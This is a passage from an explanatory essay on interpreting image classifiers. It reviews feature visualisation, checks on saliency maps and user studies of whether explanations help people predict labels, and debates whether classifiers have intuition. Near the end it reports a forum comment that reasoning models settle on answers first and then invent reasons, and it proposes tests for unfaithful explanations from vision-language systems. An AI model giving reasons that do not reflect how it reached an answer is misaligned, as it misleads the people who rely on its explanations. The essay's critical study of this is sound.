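Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also examined an unaltered network, InceptionV1. They compared the activations that class visualisations produced in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. The activations should be similar in every layer if both kinds of image reach a high score through the same units, but they were not similar in much of the network. The researchers also proved that a visualisation can reliably predict a unit's behaviour only under strong assumptions about the function the unit computes.

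Photographs altered by feature accentuation did not show this mismatch, so it comes partly from the search method, and a search that stays close to a photograph can reduce it. A visualisation can still correctly show what a unit responds to, such as eyes, even if it activates that unit through earlier units that a real eye would not use. However, it is then poor evidence about how the network recognises eyes in photographs.

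Even on the right path, a visualisation shows only what activates a unit most strongly. *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*, a post on an AI alignment forum, raises the concern that weak activations may have different kinds of causes from the strongest ones. Suppose a unit reaches 10 for eyes and 2 for leaves. Its visualisation would show eyes, but if its activation for the frog photograph is 2, the leaf could be responsible. The post leaves open how serious this is in practice.

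The image with the highest activation isn't necessarily the clearest one either. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the technique to a network that predicts brain activity from pictures and video. They synthesised images to increase the predicted activation of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. All five runs produced facial features, but the image that looked most like a face did not have the highest activation. The image they chose for comparison had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face.

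This result is limited because the network isn't a classifier, the researchers judged the faces by eye, and they used one photograph for comparison. But it agrees with what Fel and colleagues found when they removed constraints from the search. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by eye instead of by how strongly they activate the network. That makes a figure easier to read, but it favours plausible images, so readers should also see the less recognisable ones that activated the network more.

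### Checks before saying "it saw the frog's eye"

A heatmap that highlights the frog's eye is a good reason to run an experiment. The checks below need only the network, the photograph and an image editor, except for those that involve examining the network's internals.

1. Decide what the claim means. "The eye raised the score", "the score depends on the eye" and "the eye is enough" are different claims, and each needs its own edit. Measure the class score for "tree frog", not its probability.

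2. Randomise all the weights and make the map again, keeping the signs. If the spot stays on the eye, it may come from the photograph or the design of the network, and the map is no evidence of what the network learned. If it disappears, continue.

3. Make a map for "pool table" and run an edge detector on the photograph. A spot that appears in all of them doesn't explain why the label was "tree frog". Work out the chance level as well. If the frog's face fills 40% of the picture, a random map has its brightest point there 40% of the time.

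4. Paint over the eye in several ways, for example with blur, with the surrounding skin colour and with a realistic filling. Do the same to areas of equal size elsewhere on the frog and subtract the average drop, as Jaheen did for lesions. A result that appears with only one kind of filling probably comes from the filling.

5. Remove the other eye and the toes too, in combination, in case any one of them is enough by itself. Then show the eye without the rest of the frog, and the frog without its eyes.

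6. With Grad-CAM, edit the pixels directly under the spot and then the pixels around it. If the surroundings change the score more, the spot is in the wrong place for the claim.

7. Replace the eye with a black disc, a glossy bead or the eye of another animal. If the score survives, the network may be responding to a dark, shiny circle, and "eye" is the user's name for it.

8. If the claim relies on a feature visualisation, make several from different starting points and look at photographs that activate the unit weakly as well as strongly. Confirm that the unit is active at the eye in this photograph, then set it to zero and see whether the "tree frog" score falls.

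9. Repeat the edits on many photographs before saying anything about tree frogs in general. A claim about where the network learned to use eyes needs the training photographs too. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a label back to regions of particular training images, and report that this exposed spurious cues that ordinary saliency maps had missed.

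Suppose replacing the eyes in a photograph lowers the network's "tree frog" score by 2 points, replacing an equal area of skin lowers it by 0.3 on average, and both drops are similar with every kind of filling. The user can then say that this network's score for this photograph depended on the contents of the eye region by about 1.7 points more than on an average patch of skin.

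## Do the explanations help people predict what the network will do?

Someone who knows why a network labelled a photograph "tree frog" should be able to predict what will happen when a patch covers the frog's eye. The class score will fall if the label depended on the eye, but barely change if the toes were enough by themselves. Researchers therefore show people explanations and ask them to predict how the network will respond to new pictures. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines "simulatability" as the degree to which explanations help with such predictions.

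A map can do well in tests that need no human subjects and still mislead its reader. For example, integrated gradients credits the eye in the invented frog example with 2 points, so a reader might wrongly expect that covering the eye would lower the score by 2. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) point out that a complete list of a network's weights would be entirely faithful but too complex for anyone to use. A simple explanation that misrepresents the network also leads to bad predictions.

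People can predict a network's labels well without understanding how it works. If a network labels 90% of photographs correctly, a person who always predicts the correct label will be right 90% of the time. A fair test therefore needs many photographs that the network mislabels, and a comparison group that sees no explanations. An explanation can also reveal the network's label directly, as a map that spelled it out would. For this reason, Colin and colleagues showed explanations only with the practice pictures.

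### Which picture activates the unit?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualisation helps people predict the activations of single units in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs from ImageNet.

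In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. People who saw no reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, participants were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 72% of trials with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay people.

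Feature visualisation therefore helped people predict what the network would do, but less than photographs that anyone can find by searching the dataset. One objection is that the test pictures were also photographs, which favours photographic references. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images.

The experiment doesn't test Olah and colleagues' claim that optimisation separates the cause of an activation from things that accompany it. If every frog in the reference and test photographs sits on a leaf, a person who wrongly thinks the unit responds to leaves will still choose the right picture. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of an edit. They took a photograph that strongly activated a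 unit and made two copies, covering a different part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square. The square lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knew whether the unit responded to a dog's eye or to its whole face should find this easier.

| Reference images | Online participants (50 per row) | Two of the researchers |
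|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images helped no more than photographs, and no kind of reference image raised the online participants' scores by more than about 7 points. Even without references, people could guess that covering something prominent would matter. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object scored 63%. Lack of effort probably didn't cause the low scores, because two of the researchers who designed the test did only slightly better.

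Some units were much easier than others. One easy unit appeared to respond to a yellow and black pattern, which was clearly visible in both the reference and the test images. The squares had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. But the researchers had chosen the two positions to make the activations differ as much as possible, and people tended to do worse when the activations were closer.

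### Larger networks and less extreme pictures

A network with more units might be easier to interpret, because fewer features would have to share a unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the two-photograph task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 online participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned pictures.

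With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network the researchers tested with both. They made none for the vision transformers because they found no generally accepted way to do so. All three studies used Olah and colleagues' method, so they don't show how well people would do with images from MACO or a diffusion model.

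The figure of 80% also depends on testing people with the photographs that activate each unit most and least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also used test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Such a photograph still activates the unit more than about 1.27 million of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and came close to guessing when they were synthetic images. The task was harder partly because the two test pictures differed less in activation. But the tree frog photograph wasn't selected for its effect on any unit, so someone using a unit's visualisation to explain the photograph's label would face something more like this harder task.

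### Predicting a label from heatmaps

Saliency maps concern labels, so the corresponding test is whether people can predict a label. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a VGG-16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Before each answer, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, six right and six wrong. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each example, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but no one saw a map for the new photograph.

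People who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). The maps made no difference to how confident people felt. Showing the network's scores for the examples had no significant effect on accuracy.

Participants in all groups had trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Their predictions were right for 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare kinds of error, but they noticed that the maps for missed animals were usually almost blank. A map can only show evidence that the network found, so it can't show what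 else the network needed to find.

### What people notice in a heatmap

Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants to list the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among people who saw saliency maps, 83.9% of the features listed were things a map could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or fur, compared with 54.6% among people who saw no maps. For horses, people who saw maps mentioned the legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and colour and background less often.

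Colour, brightness, contrast and blur can affect a label, but a heatmap can't mark them because they are properties of the whole picture and have no specific location. Suppose a network gave greener pictures a higher "tree frog" score. A heatmap might mark the frog's legs because they are the greenest part of the photograph, and a viewer would probably conclude that the network had recognised legs. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of colour by converting photographs to greyscale, which could expose this kind of mistake.

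The researchers didn't test whether the network used colour, so the study doesn't show that its participants made this mistake. Unlike colour, the background has a location, so a map can mark it. In one of the researchers' examples, the map for "train" marked the rails under the train. If the maps for horses left the background dark, participants had a reason to mention it less.

### When heatmaps help

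The most useful results come from Colin and colleagues, who ran the same prediction test on three problems with 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the network's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new ones. Different groups saw maps from different methods or no maps. A control group saw maps computed from the photograph alone, to check whether any heatmap would help by making people pay closer attention.

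In the first problem, the network separated huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it separated two plant families by their leaves, which lay people can't easily do. The third used a standard ResNet50 on two similar ImageNet classes, kit fox and red fox. For the huskies and foxes, the researchers chose photographs so that the network misclassified half of them, so knowing the animals was little help in predicting the network's answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sessions.

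| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy in predicting the network's output by about 21 points, and SmoothGrad and occlusion also helped significantly. For leaves, the significant gains came from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. No method helped with the foxes.

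Colin and colleagues think the reason is that a heatmap shows where the network's evidence is in an image but not what that evidence is. The location is enough if a map marks snow, because the viewer can look for snow in the next photograph, but not if it marks a fox's ears. The researchers measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the study had just three problems, which differed in many other ways. If they're right, a map that marks a frog's head would do little to help people predict when a network will choose "tree frog" over "tailed frog".

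They also compared each method's usefulness with its result in the Deletion test. Methods that did better on it weren't more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. The test itself could be part of the reason, since its rankings depend on what replaces the deleted pixels.

### Telling right labels from wrong ones

People may also want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe a label. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations do this, with 950 online participants in 19 studies. They used a bird classifier for many of the tests because few people know enough about birds to answer without the explanation, and they hid the label names.

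In one task, participants saw the explanation for a single label and judged whether the label was right. With Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 72.4% of the bird classifier's correct labels, but also 67.2% of its wrong ones. For an ImageNet classifier, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. So most maps made a label look believable whether or not it was right.

In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible labels and had to pick the correct one. People who saw Grad-CAM maps picked the right label 71.2% of the time when the classifier had named the bird correctly, but 26.4% of the time when it had not, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing.

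Kim, Meister and colleagues also tested BagNets, whose maps show the exact evidence from each patch. To identify which of four labels a BagNet had assigned, participants only had to pick the map with the strongest evidence overall. For birds, they succeeded 50.4% of the time when the network's label was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong. The maps were faithful but looked too similar for people to tell apart reliably.

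The participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would give them up only for a network that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. It also objects that HIVE hides some of the numbers used by networks that compare a picture with stored patches from training photographs. HIVE tested that kind of network too, and these criticisms are reasons to doubt those results, but they matter less when people simply choose between four heatmaps.

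The mixed results are typical. Müller's (2024) review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found that saliency maps sometimes improved performance but quite often made no difference or did harm. The task mattered more than the choice of saliency method, which made surprisingly little difference. When people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its labels, maps usually helped only where the AI was wrong, but when people classified the images themselves with the AI's assistance, maps usually helped only where it was right. One possible reason is that people suspect a mistake when the map highlights an odd place, and look at the object when it highlights the right one.

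### Concept-based explanations

If heatmaps fail because they don't show what the evidence is, explanations based on concepts should do better. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 465 people, using a prediction test like Colin and colleagues'. Its method, also called VisionLogic, finds a few features sufficient to reproduce the network's label, then blurs parts of the photograph to find the regions each feature needs. The study compared it with CRAFT and with ACE, an older method that groups similar pieces of images into concepts.

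People who saw VisionLogic's explanations predicted labels significantly better than those who saw ACE's or CRAFT's, both for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers. ACE was hardly better than no explanation for huskies and wolves, and slightly worse for the other pairs. Participants without explanations already averaged 89% for otters and beavers, so there was little room to improve. For kit foxes and red foxes, VisionLogic's advantage over the other two methods was not significant, and none of the explanations did better than showing none. Concept explanations have therefore not yet solved the problem that heatmaps failed to solve, at least for these foxes.

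Other recent studies test how well people understand concepts, rather than whether they can predict the network's output. *FaCT* (2025) surveyed 38 people on how interpretable individual concepts were, showing the ten images that activated each one most, with or without the relevant regions marked. For *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described the concepts they recognised in one or two words. These tasks can show whether people recognise a concept and agree on its name, but someone who always names an "eye" concept correctly may still not know whether a network would label the frog correctly with its eyes covered.

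The main obstacle to larger experiments is the need for human participants. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Some researchers have therefore replaced the participants with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the models can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. Testing explanations of whole labels, rather than individual units, takes far fewer responses. Kim, Meister and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people.

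## Do the explanations justify saying that a classifier has intuition?

An image classifier labels a photograph almost at once and gives no reason. When a person does this, we may call it intuition, and KMWorld's magazine column *Artificial intuition* considers using the word for machine learning too. Whether the word fits depends on whether it means recognising something from experience, making skilled judgements in this way, or having a sense that something is true. Saliency maps and feature visualisation can help researchers find out which cues a classifier uses and whether those cues are reliable, but they can't show that anything seems true to the classifier.

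### Intuition as recognition

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon describes an expert cook in Singapore whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules for such things and just uses her intuition. In Simon's account, the situation provides a cue that gives her access to the answer in her memory. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he concludes. He compares it to recognising a friend. We know who it is, but we don't know which features we used, and we couldn't describe them well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out.

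Simon thought computer programs could have intuition in this sense. His example was a program made of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". One rule might retrieve a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, and another might retrieve a treatment from the diagnosis. A trained classifier has no such list of rules, but its weights similarly link features of an image to labels. If painting over the frog's eyes lowers the "tree frog" score much more than painting over other areas does, the eyes are a cue, and the label is the information they help retrieve.

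However, the classifier's recognition is more limited than the cook's. A person who recognises a friend can then remember the friend's name, job and last visit. An ImageNet classifier that outputs "tree frog" has no information about where frogs live or what they eat.

Simon's definition is also broad enough to include a supermarket scanner, which reads a barcode and retrieves a price from memory, yet nobody says that a scanner has intuition. This seems to be because the scanner didn't learn the prices from experience and anyone could write down the rule it follows. Simon's one-sentence definition doesn't require learning from experience or a rule that is hard to write down, but most people who use the word "intuition" probably expect both.

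In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we can recognise a known face among a million but usually can't say how we do it. He argued that students learn to identify rocks, plants and animals in practical classes because neither words nor pictures can convey the knowledge. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. A classifier's training resembles these classes because it consists of labelled examples without a rule.

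But Polanyi's "tacit knowing" also involves awareness. A person attends from the clues to what they indicate, with only a background awareness of the clues, and Polanyi says that attending in this way is necessarily conscious. His account is therefore a better description of how a classifier learns than of what it does afterwards.

Two of his examples resemble the experiments on classifiers. If you move your finger back and forth while looking at it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, it seems to swell as it approaches, because the paper hides the surroundings that normally help to keep its apparent size constant. As in occlusion experiments, hiding something shows that perception depended on it. In the other example, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock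 when they saw those syllables, but couldn't identify them when asked. Another psychologist disputed the result for several years before confirming it. The experiment suggests that an outside observer can discover a cue that the person using it can't name, and researchers try to do the same for classifiers with saliency maps.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described a progression from beginners, who follow rules, to experts, who respond to whole situations without them. Like an expert, a classifier has no explicit rules, but it never started by following them. This difference matters little for recognition, because a small child also learns to tell dogs from cats without first following rules.

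### Skilled intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein accept Simon's definition of intuition, but add that an intuition is skilled only if the environment provides valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. They agreed on this although Kahneman had mostly studied intuitive judgements that go wrong, and Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements are often right. A nurse who senses that a newborn has an infection may satisfy both conditions. A trader who senses that a share price will rise probably doesn't, because the price would already reflect any valid public information.

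A classifier trained on ImageNet has unusually good conditions for learning because it gets immediate feedback on more than a million photographs. Few nurses find out that quickly whether they were right. The classifier's accuracy on new photographs from the same collection directly measures its skill. For photographs like these, a good classifier seems to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition.

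A cue that is valid in one environment may not be valid in another. Fingers help to identify a tench in ImageNet, but they would not help to identify one under water. A network can therefore have skilled intuition about one set of photographs but not another. Kahneman and Klein find a similar pattern in people, which they call fractionated expertise. For example, an auditor who is good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

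They also discuss "wicked" environments, in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. A doctor in the early twentieth century often had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and made his hunches come true. Ordinary classifier training doesn't have this problem, because people choose the labels beforehand and the network's answers can't change them. The danger for a classifier is learning a cue that predicts the labels throughout the training collection but fails elsewhere.

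The photograph of the billiard ball is a harder case because the network has had no chance to learn that label but must still choose one from its list. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as one sign of genuine expertise, but a standard classifier has no output that means "this is unfamiliar". A low probability for the top label might serve as a warning, but Picard and colleagues found that ResNet50 often gave confident labels to images that contained only filler.

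People's confidence is a poor guide too. According to Kahneman and Klein, people can't tell a correct intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels. Their example is Julie, a student who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her university grades, most people immediately think of a grade as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. They answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The pneumonia network that identified the hospital made a comparable substitution. Such mistakes are a reason not to trust a classifier, but they don't show that it lacks intuition, since human intuition fails in similar ways.

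Explanations are most useful for judging skill. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. The researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and used the findings to create a training programme.

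Saliency maps can serve the same purpose as these interviews. If a map highlights the frog's eye, researchers can test whether the network used it by editing this photograph and many others. Unlike the people who interviewed the nurses, they can rerun the network on as many altered versions of a case as they like. If the tests show that the network depends on the leaf, it may not recognise a tree frog sitting on glass.

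### A sense that something is true

Philosophers usually mean something else by intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) concerns mental states in which a claim seems true, as when someone considers the claim that a square can't have five sides. It sets aside the hunches of nurses and firefighters, although it accepts that people call these intuitions as well. One definition that it discusses is:

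a person has the intuition that p if and only if it intellectually seems to that person that p.

The word "intellectually" excludes perception and memory, so on this definition even a person who looks at the photograph and sees a tree frog isn't having an intuition. A broader definition leaves the word out and includes cases in which something seems true because of how it looks. Only the broader definition could plausibly apply to an image classifier.

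Something can seem true to a person who doesn't believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line looks longer than another even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. A classifier has a score for each class, but no separate belief that could conflict with the scores. Engineers could connect it to a program that rejects "tree frog" for any photograph taken in Antarctica. A high score for "tree frog" would then stay high while the combined system gave a different answer. This conflict would have the same structure as the illusion, but it wouldn't show that the photograph seemed to the system to contain a frog. Pust (2017) explains in *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to* that some philosophers who distinguish intuitions from beliefs hold that intuitions are conscious states with a distinctive subjective character.

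Others doubt that people have such states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Timothy Williamson, who finds in himself only a conscious inclination to believe certain claims. Another view is that an intuition is a belief that a person forms without consciously inferring it from other beliefs. A classifier doesn't make conscious inferences, but a thermometer doesn't either, so on this view a classifier has intuitions only if a high class score is a belief. A heatmap can't show whether it is, because it only divides the score among parts of the picture.

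Woods argues in a doctoral thesis that philosophical intuitions are epistemic feelings, a term psychologists use for experiences that arise when one mental process monitors another, for example by registering how fluently it runs. This account suggests that researchers could search a network for a part that tracks how the classification is going and influences what happens next. Softmax isn't such a part, since it only converts the scores into probabilities. If researchers found such a part, the network would have a counterpart to what triggers these feelings in people, but it might not have the feelings.

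### What a heatmap on the frog's eye could show

Suppose a saliency map has a bright spot on the frog's eye and the spot has passed the usual checks for faithfulness. The table shows how the spot would bear on each meaning of "intuition".

| Meaning of "intuition" | What the bright spot would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition from cues | The eye is one of the cues for this label | Whether the network learned the cue, and whether a short rule would do the same job |
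| Skilled judgement | The eye is the cue whose reliability needs testing | Whether eyes identify tree frogs in other kinds of photograph |
| A sense that something is true | Nothing | Whether anything seems true to the network |

The invented frog classifier shows why the gap in the first row matters. A trained network could produce the same integrated gradients map, but nobody would say that the frog classifier has intuition, because a person wrote its one-line formula. The map doesn't show whether a classifier learned its label from a million photographs or applied a rule that a person wrote.

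We know that a real classifier learned its labels from examples because we know how it was trained, not because of any explanation method. Feature visualisation can show some of what it learned. For instance, if the class visualisation for "tree frog" contains eyes, then eyes can probably raise the score for that class in general. But feature visualisation could show the same thing about a network that an engineer had built by hand.

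### The case for using the word

The argument for saying that classifiers have intuition is that they learn from cases, and nobody can state a short rule that reproduces their labels. They also make the kind of mistake that experienced people make when a familiar cue misleads them. For example, a baseball in the image led a classifier to label a grey whale as a great white shark.

The column in KMWorld makes this case by looking at how people know things. Its author had dismissed the phrase "artificial intuition", partly because people often appeal to intuition to avoid giving reasons. But there are better examples, such as a teacher's sense that a class will enjoy an activity, which counts as intuition if the teacher can't identify what led to it but feels that it's more than a guess. The column argues that machine learning gives us a model of how a judgement can be correct without being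 explicable, because a network can compare things along millions of dimensions at once. The analogy is incomplete, because the column doesn't identify anything in a machine that corresponds to the teacher's feeling.

The claim that nobody can state the rule is also unclear. In one sense a classifier's rule is completely known, because anyone with the weights could repeat the whole calculation by hand, given enough time. But we lack a shorter description in terms of eyes, skin and leaves. Simon's view of explanation supports treating this as a real gap. He argued that science explains things at several levels, and that a theory of genetics doesn't need to mention quarks. By the same reasoning, a list of weights doesn't yet explain which cues identify a frog.

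Sometimes a judge's decisions have a short description that the judge can't give. Kahneman and Klein report a study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scales to each clinician's decisions, much as LIME fits one to a network's output. On new cases, the weighted sums were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to inconsistency, because people often judge the same case differently at different times. An ordinary classifier with fixed weights gives the same photograph the same label every time, so a simplified copy couldn't gain accuracy this way.

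A judgement is intuitive only if the judge can't give the reasons for it, whether or not other people can. The nurses' judgements were still intuitive after the researchers identified the cues, and Kahneman and Klein say that valid cues must be specifiable in principle, even if the person doesn't know what they are. So whether researchers can explain a classifier's labels doesn't determine whether it has intuition. The classifier itself meets the requirement too easily, because it outputs only a list of scores and can't state reasons for anything.

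### The case against

In people, intuition contrasts with deliberation. Psychologists often call automatic, effortless judgement "System 1" and slow, controlled reasoning "System 2". Simon describes a chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once, moving quickly and relying almost wholly on recognition. In a tournament, the same master spends much longer analysing possible continuations and plays a little better. The fire commanders in Klein's research recognised one promising plan, then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. A standard classifier has no slower method. It processes the frog and the billiard ball through the same layers, with no separate step for checking the answer. If all its labels are intuitive, the word doesn't distinguish between them.

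A defender can reply that Simon's definition doesn't require deliberation, and that a child who recognises a dog may have no slower way of doing it. The contrast between intuition and deliberation could also be between two systems, such as a program that labels a photograph of a frog directly and one that measures the frog's toe pads and compares them with a field guide. This reply supports calling a method of classification "intuitive", but it gives less support to saying that a classifier *has* intuition, which suggests that intuition is one of several abilities it could use.

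Another objection is that a classifier doesn't report anything about itself. The cook in Singapore can describe much of what she does, so when she can't explain how she knows the cooking time, we learn that she is relying on recognition rather than on reasoning she can report. A classifier has no such boundary between what it can and can't report. We could again reply that we credit young children with recognition before they can explain anything. That reply seems good for recognition but weaker for the felt kind of intuition, because a person's report is one of the main pieces of evidence that something seemed true to them.

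The dispute over describing machines in mental terms is older than modern classifiers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that in 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those terms mean. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that they used the words in exactly the same sense as for human behaviour.

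Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, made a related complaint in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). A programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead a lot of people, including himself. McDermott suggested that the programmer give it a meaningless name, such as "G0034", and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

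We can apply his test to the frog. Without the word "intuition", we can still say that the network learned from labelled photographs, that its score depends on the eye, and that it labels a certain percentage of new photographs correctly, so we lose none of the evidence. The word adds expectations based on human experts, for instance that the classifier would notice an unfamiliar object or check a doubtful answer. The billiard ball example shows that these expectations can be false.

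Simon could answer that avoiding all mental words is impractical. "Learning", "memory" and "recognition" also began as words for what people and animals do, and they cause little confusion once a field has defined them. But his and Newell's reply to Bellman depends on evidence that the human and machine processes are alike. Simon asked for such evidence when he said that programs should simulate human performance step by step. Burgert and colleagues' shuffled pictures suggest that the processes aren't always alike, because shuffling impaired recognition much more in a basic ResNet-50 than in people. The participants saw each picture too briefly to deliberate much, so the comparison was with quick human recognition. The network also recognised objects, but apparently by different cues.

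### Reasons that come after the answer

The reasons people give for their intuitive judgements are often wrong. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a false account. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

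Kahneman and Klein cite this work as a reason not to expect people to explain their decisions accurately. They also give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group whether it costs more or less than $30,000, then asking both to estimate the average price. They would expect the first group's estimates to be about $35,000 higher, because the larger number brings expensive cars to mind. People confidently deny that the number influenced them.

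A saliency map can be equally misleading, but for a different reason. A separate method produces the map, so an unfaithful map isn't a false report by the classifier about itself. When Guided Backprop draws a convincing map for a network with random weights, the fault lies with the method and with the person who believes the map. The O'Reilly article's explanation of the "pool table" label might be true, but it also comes from an outside observer rather than from the network.

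Systems that combine images with language come closer to the human case, because they can write a reason as well as a label. Such a system might label the photograph "tree frog" and add that it noticed large eyes and rounded toe pads. This explanation may not describe how it reached the label. The system also learned from a great deal of text about frogs, so it might write the same sentence even if it had based the label on the leaf.

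The forum post *Intuition in AI* complains that engineers design AI to reason step by step and neglect the "flash of knowing" that people have. A commenter replies that models often arrive at an answer in a flash, and that even models built to reason in writing have often largely settled on an answer before they start writing, then make up reasons for it. The commenter mentions "plenty of evidence" but cites no study, so the comment alone doesn't show how common this is or whether it applies to image labels.

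The stocking study suggests a test. An experimenter would first ask for a label and a reason, then edit the photograph. If the system gives the eyes as a reason but still outputs "tree frog" after the experimenter replaces them, the label didn't depend on the eyes. The experimenter should also remove the toes and the leaf, separately and together. If removing the leaf changes the label but the reason didn't mention the leaf, that omission would be the closest parallel to the shoppers' failure to mention position.

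A useful control would be to give another language model the words "tree frog" without the photograph and ask it to explain why a picture might have that label. If its reasons match the first system's, those reasons may be general knowledge about frogs and contain little information about this photograph. This control serves the same purpose as Adebayo and colleagues' edge detector.

If the tests showed that a system's reasons were false, that would mean the part of the system that writes reasons has limited access to whatever produced the label, or makes little use of it. The shoppers had a similar limitation, but this alone wouldn't show that the system had human-like intuition. The shoppers may also have felt that one pair was better, and the tests give no evidence of such a feeling in a machine.

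### The researchers' own intuitions

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the people who study networks rely too much on intuition and on pictures that feel explanatory, and that this has sometimes led to misleading conclusions and only the appearance of progress. A striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network even if it doesn't represent the network faithfully.

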